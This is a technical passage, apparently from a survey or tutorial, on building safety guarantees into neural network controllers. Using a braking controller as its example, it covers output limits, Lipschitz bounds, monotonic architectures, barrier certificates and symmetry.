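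Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Pinet*, return to the true nearest point and calculate it in repeated steps. For the limit f + b ≤ 8, they add a third number, t, and split the limit into two conditions, t = f + b and t ≤ 8. Finding the nearest point that meets either condition alone is easy. The algorithm alternates between the two, and its answers converge on the nearest point that meets both.

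In practice the algorithm stops after a set number of steps, so t may still be slightly above 8. It does equal the sum of f and b, because Pinet returns a point that satisfies the equations exactly. Grontas and colleagues counted a problem as solved if no constraint was off by more than 0.001 and the objective was within 5% of a conventional solver's. Pinet met this standard on the vast majority of their test problems, the largest of which had 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. An older method called DC3, which repairs violations in small steps, was slightly faster but left unacceptably large violations on the large problems.

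A total of 8.0009 would pass that test but still break a required limit of 8. If engineers can prove that the remaining error never exceeds 0.001, they can set the layer's limit to 7.999. A low error on test problems is weaker evidence, because the layer may converge more slowly on other inputs.

Pinet handles only convex sets. HardNet++, the layer by Goertzen and colleagues, extends repeated projection to nonlinear constraints. However, its proof shows only that the output approaches the permitted set as the number of steps grows, provided the constraints are smooth and well-behaved enough. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids repeated steps by pulling the raw output towards the inside of a convex set. According to the survey of related methods in *SLP-ProbHard* (2026), the result always lies strictly inside the set, so the controller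 would again approach full braking but never reach it.

| Last step | Is the output always permitted? | Can it reach the limits? | What a reviewer inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Yes | Yes | The two limits and the position of the step |
| Scaled sigmoid | Yes | No | The formula and its scale |
| ConstraintNet | Yes, if the corners are right | No | The code that calculates the corners |
| HardNet | Yes, if the limits are compatible and the rows independent | Yes | The matrix, and an argument that both conditions hold for every input |
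| Pinet | Equations yes, inequalities to within a tolerance | To within the tolerance | The constraints, the number of steps and a bound on the remaining error |

The table describes exact arithmetic, and deployed code also has rounding errors.

### Where the limits come from

Engineers were building output limits into neural networks for safety by 2005. In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd and Kelly (2005) described a hybrid network whose contents people could read as fuzzy rules, which have graded conditions such as "speed is high". The network could adapt as the engine wore out, but only within bounds that engineers had derived from a hazard analysis. Kurd and Kelly demonstrated it on a simulated engine.

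Kurd, Kelly and colleagues were more cautious in a later paper, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*. They still held that the bounds guaranteed the network's behaviour and prevented the failures that the analysis had identified, but they reported that safety engineers could not practically determine such bounds for controllers with several inputs. The bounds were also fixed, while the safe bound can change with circumstances. In their example, the turbine blades should stay at about 813°C in normal operation, but a pilot who needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision may accept 1,730°C. A controller held to the normal limit would protect the engine but make the collision more likely.

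Kurd and colleagues proposed recalculating the bounds during flight. They pointed out that this creates a new hazard, because the output may jump to get back inside bounds that move while the engine is running. Bounds on the output, fixed or moving, do not prevent jumps. For example, a braking controller could satisfy R1 and still jump from 0 to 8 m/s² when the measured gap changes from 10.00 to 9.99 metres.

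### The Lipschitz bound

R5 rules out such jumps by allowing braking to change by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre of gap. This is a Lipschitz bound, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A function f has the Lipschitz bound L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

For a controller, the bound limits the effect of sensor errors. Under R5, an error of 0.4 metres in the measured gap can change the braking by at most 0.2 m/s².

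Bounds multiply when one layer feeds another. If the first layer's output changes by at most 3 per unit of input, and the second layer's by at most 2 per unit of what it receives, the two together change by at most 6. If several paths run side by side, their contributions add up. In the braking controller, a change of 1 metre in d changes the weighted sum in h1 by 0.1 and the one in h2 by 0.3. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so it cannot enlarge these changes. The last layer multiplies h1 by 1 and h2 by 0.5, so the braking changes by at most

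0.1 + 0.5·0.3 = 0.25

per metre, which meets R5. The controller actually reaches this figure. At v = 10, braking rises from 5.25 to 5.5 as the gap shrinks from 5 metres to 4.

The last step also counts as a layer. Clipping has a slope of 0 or 1, so it leaves the bound at 0.25. The scaled sigmoid has a slope of up to 2, so using it with the same weights would raise the bound to 0.5, which only just meets R5.

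Adding up paths is impractical for a large network, so engineers usually work with whole layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, also called its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input. It is about 0.362 for the controller's first layer and 1.118 for its second, and their product is 0.404. The true maximum for a combined change in d and v is lower, at 0.354, because the direction that the first layer stretches most is not the one that the second layer responds to most.

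That gap is small for two layers but can become very large for dozens. Finding the exact value is NP-hard (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, *LiST*, 2026), so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) got a tighter estimate with a method called RS-LMI, which lowered the proven bound for a small image classifier from 35.45 to 13.58.

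A spectral norm also combines quantities with different units, such as metres and metres per second, so its value depends on the units chosen. The bound in *TACO* explicitly includes this effect by multiplying the product of the layers' limits by the norms of the scales applied to the inputs and outputs. Changing an input from metres to kilometres without adjusting the weights therefore changes the bound.

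### Norm-constrained and orthogonal layers

Training tends to increase the weights, so a network that must stay within a bound needs a limit on them. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), a study of walking robots, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Each layer then has a bound of 1, and so does the whole network if its activation functions do. In TACO, the training program calculates each layer's norm after every update and scales the weights down if the norm exceeds the limit. The resulting controller flew a real aircraft.

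Engineers can meet R5 with a network whose bound is 1 by multiplying the gap by 0.5 before it enters the network. A 1-metre change in the gap then changes the network's input by 0.5, so the output changes by at most 0.5. They can choose a different factor for the closing speed.

Dividing by the norm reduces the stretch in the most-stretched direction to 1 and in the others to less than 1, so most differences between inputs may fade over many layers. Orthogonal layers avoid this because they preserve the length of every input, as a rotation does. They also make the product of the layers' bounds a much closer estimate of the true bound.

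Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, sort the ways to obtain such layers by where the restriction acts. The first method adds a penalty during training that brings each matrix closer to orthogonal but does not guarantee that it becomes orthogonal. The second calculates the matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix, one such formula turns a single number into a rotation by that angle, so training can change the number freely and the matrix still preserves lengths. The third starts training with orthogonal matrices and uses only updates that keep them orthogonal.

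The rest of the network must also preserve length. ReLU loses length by discarding negative values, so many of these networks use activation functions that sort values or take absolute values. Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, are harder to restrict. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, proved that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly with its sign reversed. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts.

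Attention, the central operation in language models, has no finite Lipschitz bound. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit. Modified versions exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What a Lipschitz bound costs

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from image classifiers, which return one score per class and choose the highest. If the network has a bound of L, the choice cannot change until the image has changed by at least

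(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because two scores can move towards each other at the same time. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the answer is safe against any change to the input smaller than about 0.99. A wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one, so researchers measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with at least a chosen safe distance.

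Hu and colleagues report the following results. A distance of 36/255 means changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or changing many values by less.

| Test images | Safe distance | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
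| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The ImageNet networks have 2 billion weights. ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 25 million weights, reaches about 76% accuracy on the same images. By 2021, the best ordinary networks had passed 90% on ImageNet and 99% on CIFAR-10, using much more training data. The gap is narrowing, though. Earlier Lipschitz networks in the same comparison, trained without generated images, reached at most 49.3% on ImageNet.

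*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that a bound of 1 does not limit a classifier's accuracy at all, which seems to contradict these figures, but both can be right. Dividing every score by 32 turns a network with a bound of 32 into one with a bound of 1 and leaves the highest score highest. The differences between scores shrink by the same factor as the bound, so the safe distance stays the same. Accuracy falls when training also has to produce large safe distances, or when a fixed training recipe does not allow for the smaller scores. With one such recipe, Chiron and colleagues found that a classifier with a bound of 1 was much less accurate than one with a bound of 32. The object detector *LipSSD* (2026) shows the same trade-off. One version performs better on a difficult set of photographs because its layers have a larger bound.

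A controller cannot use this trick, because its output is an actual braking rate in m/s². If R5 allows 0.5 per metre, the gap must change by at least 16 metres for the controller to go from no braking to the full 8 m/s² at a constant closing speed. The first version, at 0.25, would need at least 32 metres. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) objects that no single limit suits every region of the input, so applying one everywhere can rule out the best controller. For example, a car may need gentle changes at 60 metres and abrupt ones at 10. Engineers should therefore compare the limit with the steepest response the task requires before training. The image results are a poor guide here, since the first version meets R5 with room to spare and without special layers.

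### Checking a Lipschitz bound

The reviewer's check depends on what the team exported, as with the absolute-value layers for monotonicity. If the deployed network still calculates its orthogonal matrices from unrestricted numbers, the reviewer checks the formula. Many teams instead store the finished matrices so that the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. In that case, someone has to calculate the norms of the stored matrices and multiply them.

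The power method, the usual way to calculate a spectral norm, is unsuitable for this purpose because its estimates are too low until it converges. It starts with an arbitrary direction, measures how much the matrix stretches it, and repeatedly turns it towards the direction of greatest stretch. For the controller's first layer, starting with a change in d alone, the first two estimates are 0.316 and 0.3605, while the true value is 0.3618. A team that stops early will therefore claim a tighter bound than the network has. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above.

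For a small network, a reviewer can confirm R5 with a calculator by using a cruder upper limit for each layer, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This limit is √0.15 = 0.387 for the first layer and 1.118 for the second, and their product, 0.433, is still below 0.5.

Software that certifies larger networks needs its own review. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and others that found exploitable errors in the reference code for one well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as safe, but the researchers could find changes within the certified distance that altered the network's answers.

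## Building in monotonicity

R2 requires that the braking never falls when the gap d shrinks or the closing speed v rises. The first version of the controller meets this requirement through the signs of six weights, and the same method works for networks of any size. But the simplest form of the method rules out many useful braking curves, a problem researchers have worked on since the 1990s.

### Full and partial monotonicity

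A function f is non-decreasing in an input x if raising x never lowers the output, whatever fixed values the other inputs have:

x ≤ x′ implies f(x, other inputs) ≤ f(x′, other inputs)

A function is non-increasing in x if its output never rises as x increases and the other inputs stay fixed. A fully monotonic function has a required direction for every input, and a partially monotonic one only for some. R2 is a partial requirement because it requires the braking to be non-increasing in d and non-decreasing in v but does not constrain the lateral offset y.

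If monotonicity in each input holds at "whatever fixed values" the other input takes, the braking cannot fall when the gap shrinks and the speed rises together, because the change can be split into two steps. Between d = 20, v = 10 and d = 10, v = 15, the controller's braking rises from 2 to 4 as the gap shrinks, then to 5.25 as the speed rises. Varying one input at a time from a single starting point, as in the plots by Liu and colleagues, does not establish that monotonicity holds at all fixed values.

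### Why the signs of the weights are enough

The basic construction requires every weight to be non-negative and every activation function to be non-decreasing. The biases can take any value. If one input rises, each weighted sum in the first layer gains a non-negative multiple of the increase, so it rises or stays the same. Because the activation functions are non-decreasing, the output of every unit in that layer also rises or stays the same. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the network's output cannot fall.

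An input that should lower the output enters with a minus sign. Writing g for −d turns the controller into

h1 = max(0, 0.1g + 0.2v + 2)

h2 = max(0, 0.3g + 0.1v + 4)

a = h1 + 0.5·h2

No weight is negative, so the braking never falls when g or v rises, as R2 requires. A reviewer can also leave d as it is and multiply the weights along each path to the output. The two paths from d give −0.1 and −0.3 · 0.5 = −0.15, and the two from v give 0.2 and 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05. Clipping to the range 0 to 8 is non-decreasing, so adding it for R1 preserves R2.

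An input with no required direction, such as y, can have first-layer weights of either sign. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), which uses such a network in a physical simulation, assigns each input an indicator of 1, −1 or 0. The first layer then replaces each of that input's weights w with |w|, −|w| or w, respectively, and all later layers use |w|.

Engineers can reset negative weights to zero after each training step, as in *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020), instead of taking absolute values inside the layer. The guarantee then depends on the stored weights being nonnegative, not on the graph.

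### The convexity problem

With ReLU, the basic construction can only produce convex functions. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The network uses only three operations, and each produces a convex function. A weighted sum of the inputs is convex, the larger of a convex function and zero is convex, and so is any sum of convex functions with non-negative weights.

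Suppose engineers want the braking to build up early and then level off. At v = 10, it should be 2 at a gap of 20 metres, 5 at 15 metres and 6 at 10 metres. The line between the two outer points passes through 4 at 15 metres, so a convex function that fits both of them can return at most 4 there. Spreading the error over the three points still leaves an error of at least 0.5 at one of them, however many units or layers the network has and however long it is trained. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the square root as another example. Every network of this kind is wrong by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1.

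The problem is worse for the lateral offset y. The later weights are constrained, so the braking is convex in y too, even though the first-layer weights on y are free. R3 makes the braking equal at y and −y, and y = 0 lies halfway between them. The controller could therefore never brake harder for an object straight ahead than for one three metres to the side.

For a long time the usual remedy was a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid, which is not convex. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, name two drawbacks. Bounded units can stall training, as the scaled sigmoid does, and poorly chosen starting weights make this worse. The network's output also levels off outside the training data, even where the real trend continues. This levelling off hardly matters for braking, which has to stay between 0 and 8.

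### Min-max networks and lattices

Joseph Sill's min-max network of 1997 avoids the problem with two simple operations. As Mikulincer and Reichman describe it, the first layer contains weighted sums with non-negative weights, arranged in groups. The second layer takes the largest value in each group, and the output is the smallest of these. Taking a maximum or a minimum preserves monotonicity, and the minimum allows curves that bend the other way. Two groups of one sum each are enough for the braking curve above:

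a = min(14 − 0.6d, 8 − 0.2d)

This returns 2 at 20 metres, 5 at 15 and 6 at 10. Sill proved that such networks can approximate every monotonic function on a bounded range. They are awkward to train because only one weighted sum determines the output for any given input, so each example adjusts only that sum. Christian Igel's smooth min-max network (2024) replaces the maximum and minimum with smoothed versions so that each example adjusts several sums.

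Lattice methods start from a lookup table instead. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, describe them as interpolation on a grid with constraints on the values at the grid points. A small lattice for the controller could have six stored values:

| | d = 10 | d = 15 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| v = 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

At d = 12.5 and v = 10, the lattice returns 5.5, halfway between 6 and 5. The values never rise from left to right and never fall from top to bottom. Between grid points, the slope is an average of the differences between neighbouring values, so it has the right sign everywhere. A reviewer needs only seven comparisons to check this. Each stored number is also the braking for a stated situation, so engineers can trace it in a way they cannot trace an ordinary weight.

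The table becomes too large when there are many inputs. Even with two grid points per input, 20 inputs need over a million values. The deep lattice networks that Seungil You and colleagues introduced in 2017 avoid this by combining many small lattices in layers. However, stored values in the later layers no longer refer to a gap or a speed, so most of the readability is lost.

### Mixing activation functions

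In 2023, Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana kept the sign rules and changed the activation functions. Some units use ReLU and others use its point reflection, −ReLU(−z), which equals min(0, z). The reflected version leaves negative sums unchanged and replaces positive ones with zero. It never decreases, but it bends downwards where ReLU bends upwards. One unit of each kind produces the desired braking curve:

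a = max(0, 8 − 0.2d) + min(0, 6 − 0.4d)

At 20 metres this is 4 − 2 = 2. At 15 and 10 metres the second term is zero, which leaves 5 and 6. Reflected units also solve the problem with y. The sum min(0, 1.5 − y) + min(0, 1.5 + y) is zero for objects within 1.5 metres of the car's path and decreases beyond that distance on either side.

Their proof that the network can approximate any monotonic function relies on a third group of units, which use a bounded activation function. The proof needs more layers as the number of inputs grows, although a few layers worked well in practice. Sartor and colleagues explained why by proving that four layers always suffice, without the bounded units, if successive activation functions flatten out on opposite sides, as ReLU and its reflection do.

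The proof constructs a staircase function. Applying ReLU to min(0, αx − 0.5) + 1 gives a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 around x = 0, and a large α makes the ramp almost as steep as a step. The first three layers combine these ramps into units that switch on once the inputs reach a given level, and the last layer adds the increments. For the three braking values, the last layer would start from 2, add 3 at the first level and add 1 at the second. The increments are never negative because the target function is monotonic. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, and steps this steep would violate R5.

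Sartor and colleagues also found that requiring every weight to be zero or negative, instead of zero or positive, removes the convexity problem. Each layer then reverses the direction of the input's effect, but if the number of layers is even, the reversals cancel and the network is still monotonic. With plain ReLU and at least four layers, it can approximate any monotonic function, which the non-negative version cannot do. The difference arises because a ReLU unit between two negative weights behaves like a reflected ReLU unit between two positive ones.

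Their recommended layer allows weights of either sign. For each weight w and incoming value x, it adds

w · ReLU(x) if w is positive, and w · ReLU(−x) if w is negative

In the second case, ReLU(−x) never increases with x, so multiplying it by a negative weight gives a contribution that never decreases. For w = −0.5, the contribution is −1 at x = −2 and 0 at x = 2. The layer is therefore monotonic whatever weights training produces. The proof covers activation functions that flatten out on at least one side. The question is still open for functions that flatten out on neither side, such as Leaky ReLU.

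Other constructions are also designed to be monotone whatever the weights are. Krasnov and colleagues put a learned curve on every connection in the network. Such a curve rises if its coefficients increase, so they calculate each coefficient by adding the exponential of a free number to the previous one. The exponential is always positive, so the coefficients always increase. Another approach, which *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) attributes to Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), uses a network to calculate a positive slope and then integrates it. A computer approximates the integral by a finite sum, so a reviewer would also have to confirm that the approximation never reverses the function's direction.

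### A Lipschitz bound plus a linear term

The construction in Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, does without sign rules. It starts with a network g whose output changes by at most λ per unit of any input, and adds a linear term that rises at the rate λ in each monotonic input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotonic inputs)

The slope of g lies between −λ and λ, so the slope of f in each of these inputs lies between 0 and 2λ. For the controller, with λ = 0.25, this becomes

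a = g(d, v, y) − 0.25d + 0.25v

The slope with respect to d now lies between −0.5 and 0, so this one construction meets both R2, which requires that the slope never be positive, and R5, which limits its steepness to 0.5 per metre.

To confirm the bound on g, a reviewer adds up the absolute weights leaving each unit, takes the largest total in each layer and multiplies these maximums together. The product must not exceed λ. The reviewer also checks that the activation functions do not enlarge changes in their input, and that the linear term has the right coefficient and signs.

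The braking should stay at zero when the road is clear, so g has to cancel the linear term exactly, which takes the full slope its bound allows. ReLU networks with limited weights struggle to reach that slope, so Nolte and colleagues use an activation function that sorts values in groups. Polo-Molina and colleagues object that engineers must know the steepness of the target function in advance, and that deep networks need severe scaling of the weights. For the controller, R5 already specifies the steepness.

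Nolte and colleagues developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where protons collide 40 million times a second. The experiments cannot store all the data, so software must decide immediately which collisions to keep. One task is to recognise particles containing a beauty or charm quark, which travel about a centimetre before they decay. Physicists wanted the network's score never to fall as the distance travelled or the sideways momentum rises, because unusual events may reveal new physics. But many extreme examples in the training data came from detector faults and were labelled "background", so training on them would tend to lower the score for such events.

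In a simplified version with two inputs, an ordinary network rejected candidates that had travelled very far. The monotonic network kept them, and its detection rate was almost constant for lifetimes above a few picoseconds. Its overall detection rate was a few per cent lower, but the physicists considered the loss worthwhile. LHCb was using the architecture in 2022 to select data at about 40 terabits per second.

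### What a reviewer checks

| Construction | The guarantee rests on | What a reviewer inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative stored weights | A weight condition | The sign of every weight, and the activation functions |
| Absolute values taken inside the layer | The graph | The absolute-value step in every layer |
| Min-max network | A weight condition | The signs in the first layer, and the maximum and minimum steps |
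| Lattice | A weight condition | The order of neighbouring stored values |
| Mixed activations | The graph or a weight condition, as for the first two rows | The same, plus the reflected functions |
| Switch layer of Sartor and colleagues | The graph | The split into positive and negative weights |
| Learned curves of Krasnov and colleagues | The graph | The exponentials and the running sum |
| Lipschitz bound plus linear term | A weight condition | The totals of absolute weights, and the linear term |

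Where the table lists the graph, it assumes that the deployed network still performs these steps.

### How large a monotonic network must be

A construction that can approximate every monotonic function may still need an impractical number of units. Mikulincer and Reichman studied networks with non-negative weights and threshold units, which return 1 if their sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Two layers cannot always fit monotonic data with two or more inputs, but four layers can fit any n monotonic data points with dn + 2n units, where d is the number of inputs. Some sets of n points require n units in the first layer alone, while ordinary networks can fit them with far fewer.

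They also proved that for some monotonic functions, a monotonic network needs exponentially many units in the number of inputs to keep its error below 1/2, while an ordinary network can approximate the same functions closely with only polynomially many. The proof adapts a result about logic circuits, where banning NOT gates has a similar effect to banning negative weights in a network. Without NOT gates, a circuit may have to be exponentially larger, even if the function can be computed without them.

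This is a worst case, and practical problems can be much easier. On a set of criminal records, the network of Nolte and colleagues had 37 parameters, few enough for a person to check by hand. It was slightly more accurate than the 23,112-parameter network that Liu and colleagues had certified with a solver. For a braking controller with three inputs, exponential growth is not a practical concern.

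### Benchmark results

Researchers usually compare these constructions on the same few datasets. The criminal records (COMPAS) have 13 features (4 monotonic), and the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend. The loan data have 28 features (5 monotonic), the heart disease data 13 (2 monotonic) and the fuel economy data 7 (3 monotonic). The blog data have about 280 features (8 monotonic) and concern the number of comments on blog posts. The first six rows of the table come from Sartor and colleagues and the last two from Krasnov and colleagues. Higher values are better in the first three columns, and lower values are better in the last two.

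| Construction | Criminal records | Loans | Heart disease | Fuel economy (squared error) | Blog comments (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 | 0.154 |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 10.14 | 0.163 |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 13.34 | 0.161 |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 8.37 | 0.154 |
| Lipschitz bound plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 7.58 | 0.160 |
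| Switch layer | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 | 0.149 |
| Smooth min-max | 69.5% | 65.4% | 88.5% | 7.51 | 0.192 |
| Learned curves | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% | 6.7 | 0.154 |

The original min-max and lattice networks do worse than the newer constructions on most of the datasets. The newer constructions differ too little on criminal records and loans to choose between them on those results. The best fuel economy figure is uncertain, with a spread of 4.2 either way. Making the smooth min-max network smaller and giving it fewer features reduced its error on the blog dataset from 0.192 to 0.154, so tuning can matter as much as the construction.

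The first row is perhaps the most useful for a safety team. Plain non-negative weights with a sigmoid come within half a percentage point of the best result on criminal records and loans, and fall clearly behind only on heart disease and fuel economy. On criminal records they also do slightly better than the networks that Liu and colleagues certified with a solver, so those networks are no longer more accurate than non-negative weights there.

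The constraint can also help when the true relationship is monotonic. Krasnov and colleagues trained networks on artificial monotonic functions whose values lie between 0 and 1. With six inputs, their monotonic network had a median squared error of 0.05, and a smooth min-max network had 0.02. The same architecture as theirs without the constraint had an error of 16,063. An error that large suggests the unconstrained network failed altogether, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

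### Credit scoring

Lenders have reason to want monotonic models because a customer whose score falls after paying off debt will ask for an explanation. For the loan data in the table, the predicted risk of default must not fall as the number of bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio rises, and must not rise with credit score, length of employment or income.

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation calls for "plausible and intuitive" estimates from banks' internal models for rating borrowers. The European Banking Authority expects an assessment of the economic relationship between each risk factor and the result. Polo-Molina and colleagues interpret this as a demand for partial monotonicity. Their reading is reasonable, but the phrase "plausible and intuitive" does not mention monotonicity, so a bank that adopts this reading should record it as its own interpretation.

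FICO's *Trusted AI*, a blog post by the American credit-scoring company, describes a version of the sign rule that permits negative weights. Every unit has a "polarity" of 1, −1 or 0. A weight must be positive if it connects units of the same polarity and negative if it connects units of opposite polarity. If either unit has polarity 0, the weight can have any sign. In FICO's example, the share of the balance that a customer repays enters a hidden unit with a weight of −2.2, and that unit enters the score with a weight of −1.7. The product is positive, so repaying more raises the score. The training program re-estimates the polarities of the hidden units after each round. A reviewer can check the finished network without the polarities by multiplying the signs of the weights along each path from a constrained input. No path may have the wrong sign, even if it passes through a unit with polarity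 0.

### Output ranges and safety certificates

A monotonic network takes its extreme values at opposite corners of an input range, so a single evaluation can also check R4. In the region R4 covers, braking is weakest at d = 5, v = 0, where the first version returns 1.5 + 0.5 · 2.5 = 2.75. A result of 6 or more would have proved R4 for the whole region.

The mixed-monotone networks of Fingerhut and colleagues use the same shortcut, but each is the difference of two monotonic networks, so it may not be monotonic itself and would not guarantee requirement R2. In tests with eight layers, their output ranges were 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN, a leading verification method, but took 0.21 milliseconds to compute instead of 4,330. For a model of connected water tanks, a small training penalty on width reduced the calculated range from 1.88 times the observed range to the same width, while R²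 fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. A penalty 100 times larger reduced R² to 0.86. The ranges apply to the network's output, and the real tanks may behave differently from the model.

A more ambitious use is to prove that a whole system stays safe. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state, with three properties:

1. B is at most γ in every starting state.
2. B is at least η in every unsafe state, where η is greater than δ and δ is at least γ.
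3. If B is at most δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step.

A system that starts below δ can then never reach an unsafe state. Checking the third property for infinitely many states is normally the hard part. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this check for monotonic systems, in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower state later. Road traffic is an example, since more cars on one stretch do not normally lead to fewer cars further along.

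The check divides the states into boxes and tests only the lowest and highest corners of each. A box passes if B is above δ at the lowest corner, or if one step from the highest corner leads to a state where B is at most δ. In the first case, B is above δ throughout the box, so there is nothing to prove. In the second, every other state in the box leads to a state no higher than the one reached from the highest corner, so B is at most δ there too. The argument needs B to be monotonic, which a monotonic network guarantees.

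Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, extended the method to several steps at a time and designed max-monotone networks for it. These networks calculate the largest of the state variables and the maxima of several non-negative weighted sums. Each result passes through its own small monotonic network, and the smallest of these networks' outputs is the final output. Like Sill's networks, max-monotone networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth monotonic function on a bounded range.

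The method certified a model of freeway traffic with 1,000 state variables in about 9 minutes, using 151,001 simulator samples. It certified a 13,659-variable network of oscillators, based on a European power grid, in 13 minutes, using 13,666 samples. Of the two methods used for comparison, one did not converge within 12 hours on either system and the other ran out of memory.

The proofs assume that the real system is monotonic and that raising any variable in an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. The braking car does not satisfy the first assumption, even with a controller that meets R2. Suppose two cars are each closing at 10 m/s. One has a gap of 10 metres and brakes at 4 m/s², and the other has a gap of 20 metres and brakes at 2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the closer car's closing speed is 9.6 m/s and the other's is 9.8 m/s, so the car that began in the more dangerous state now has the lower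 closing speed. Alavi and colleagues note that engineers can embed any system in a larger monotonic one, but this takes extra variables and further analysis.

### Errors in the inputs

R2 constrains how the controller responds to its inputs, so a controller can be monotonic and still brake by the wrong amount when the measured gap is wrong. If v is 10 and the true gap is 10 metres but the sensor reports 20, the controller brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4.

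Sensor errors can even make the braking weaker as the true gap shrinks. Suppose the true gap shrinks from 12 to 10 metres while the reading rises from 10.5 to 11.5. At v = 10, the braking falls from 3.875 to 3.625. If the sensor's error never exceeds 1.5 metres, this can happen only when the true gap shrinks by less than 3 metres, because a larger decrease always lowers the reading too. R2 should therefore refer to the measured gap, and a separate requirement should limit the sensor's error.

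The choice of inputs can weaken the guarantee in a similar way. Suppose a later version also receives the time to collision, d/v, as an input with no required direction. When the gap shrinks, so does the time to collision, and the network's braking output could fall as a result. The car could then violate R2 even if every sign the reviewer checks for d and v is correct. To prevent this, engineers have to list every input that depends on the gap or the closing speed and either give it a direction consistent with R2 or leave it out. For time to collision, they can require that braking never increase as the input increases, provided v is positive.

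## Building in invariance and symmetry

The first version of the controller meets R3, the requirement for equal braking at lateral offsets y and −y, only because it ignores y. It therefore brakes as hard for an object ten metres to the side as for one straight ahead. A more useful controller would use y and still treat left and right alike.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let T be a transformation of the input, such as replacing y with −y or shifting an image by one pixel. A function f is invariant under T if, for every input x,

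f(T(x)) = f(x)

R3 is an invariance requirement. A function is equivariant if its output changes in step with the input:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

where T′ is the matching transformation of the output. If the controller also steered, an object on the left would call for a turn to the right, and the mirrored object would call for an equal turn to the left. The steering angle should therefore be equivariant, with T′ reversing its sign. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) gives the same pair of definitions for shifted images. The label "dog" should stay the same when the dog moves across the picture, but an outline drawn around the dog should move with it.

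In *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022) treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which T′, the transformation applied to the output, leaves it unchanged. They also note that a network that always returns zero is perfectly invariant, so a proof of invariance does not show that a network performs well.

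### Features that the transformation leaves unchanged

The simplest construction gives the network |y| instead of y. Since |−y| = |y|, the network receives identical inputs in the two situations, provided no other input depends on which side the object is on. It therefore returns identical outputs, whatever its weights. The trace for R3 can then point to the line of code that calculates |y|.

Using |y| also avoids the convexity problem, which kept a monotonic ReLU controller from braking hardest for an object straight ahead. The first-layer weight on |y| can be negative:

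h1 = max(0, −0.1d + 0.2v − 0.4|y| + 2)

At d = 10 and v = 10, the braking is now 4.0 for y = 0 and 3.6 for both y = 1 and y = −1.

Suitable features are harder to find for richer inputs, and they can discard too much. Suppose the controller also receives the object's sideways velocity w, with positive values of y and w both pointing left. An object at y = 2 with w = 1 is moving away from the car's path, while one at y = −2 with w = 1 is moving towards it. Taking absolute values turns both into (2, 1), so the network cannot distinguish them.

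### Averaging over the transformed inputs

Engineers can also leave the network alone and run it on every transformed version of the input. For R3 there are two versions:

a(d, v, y) = ½ · [f(d, v, y) + f(d, v, −y)]

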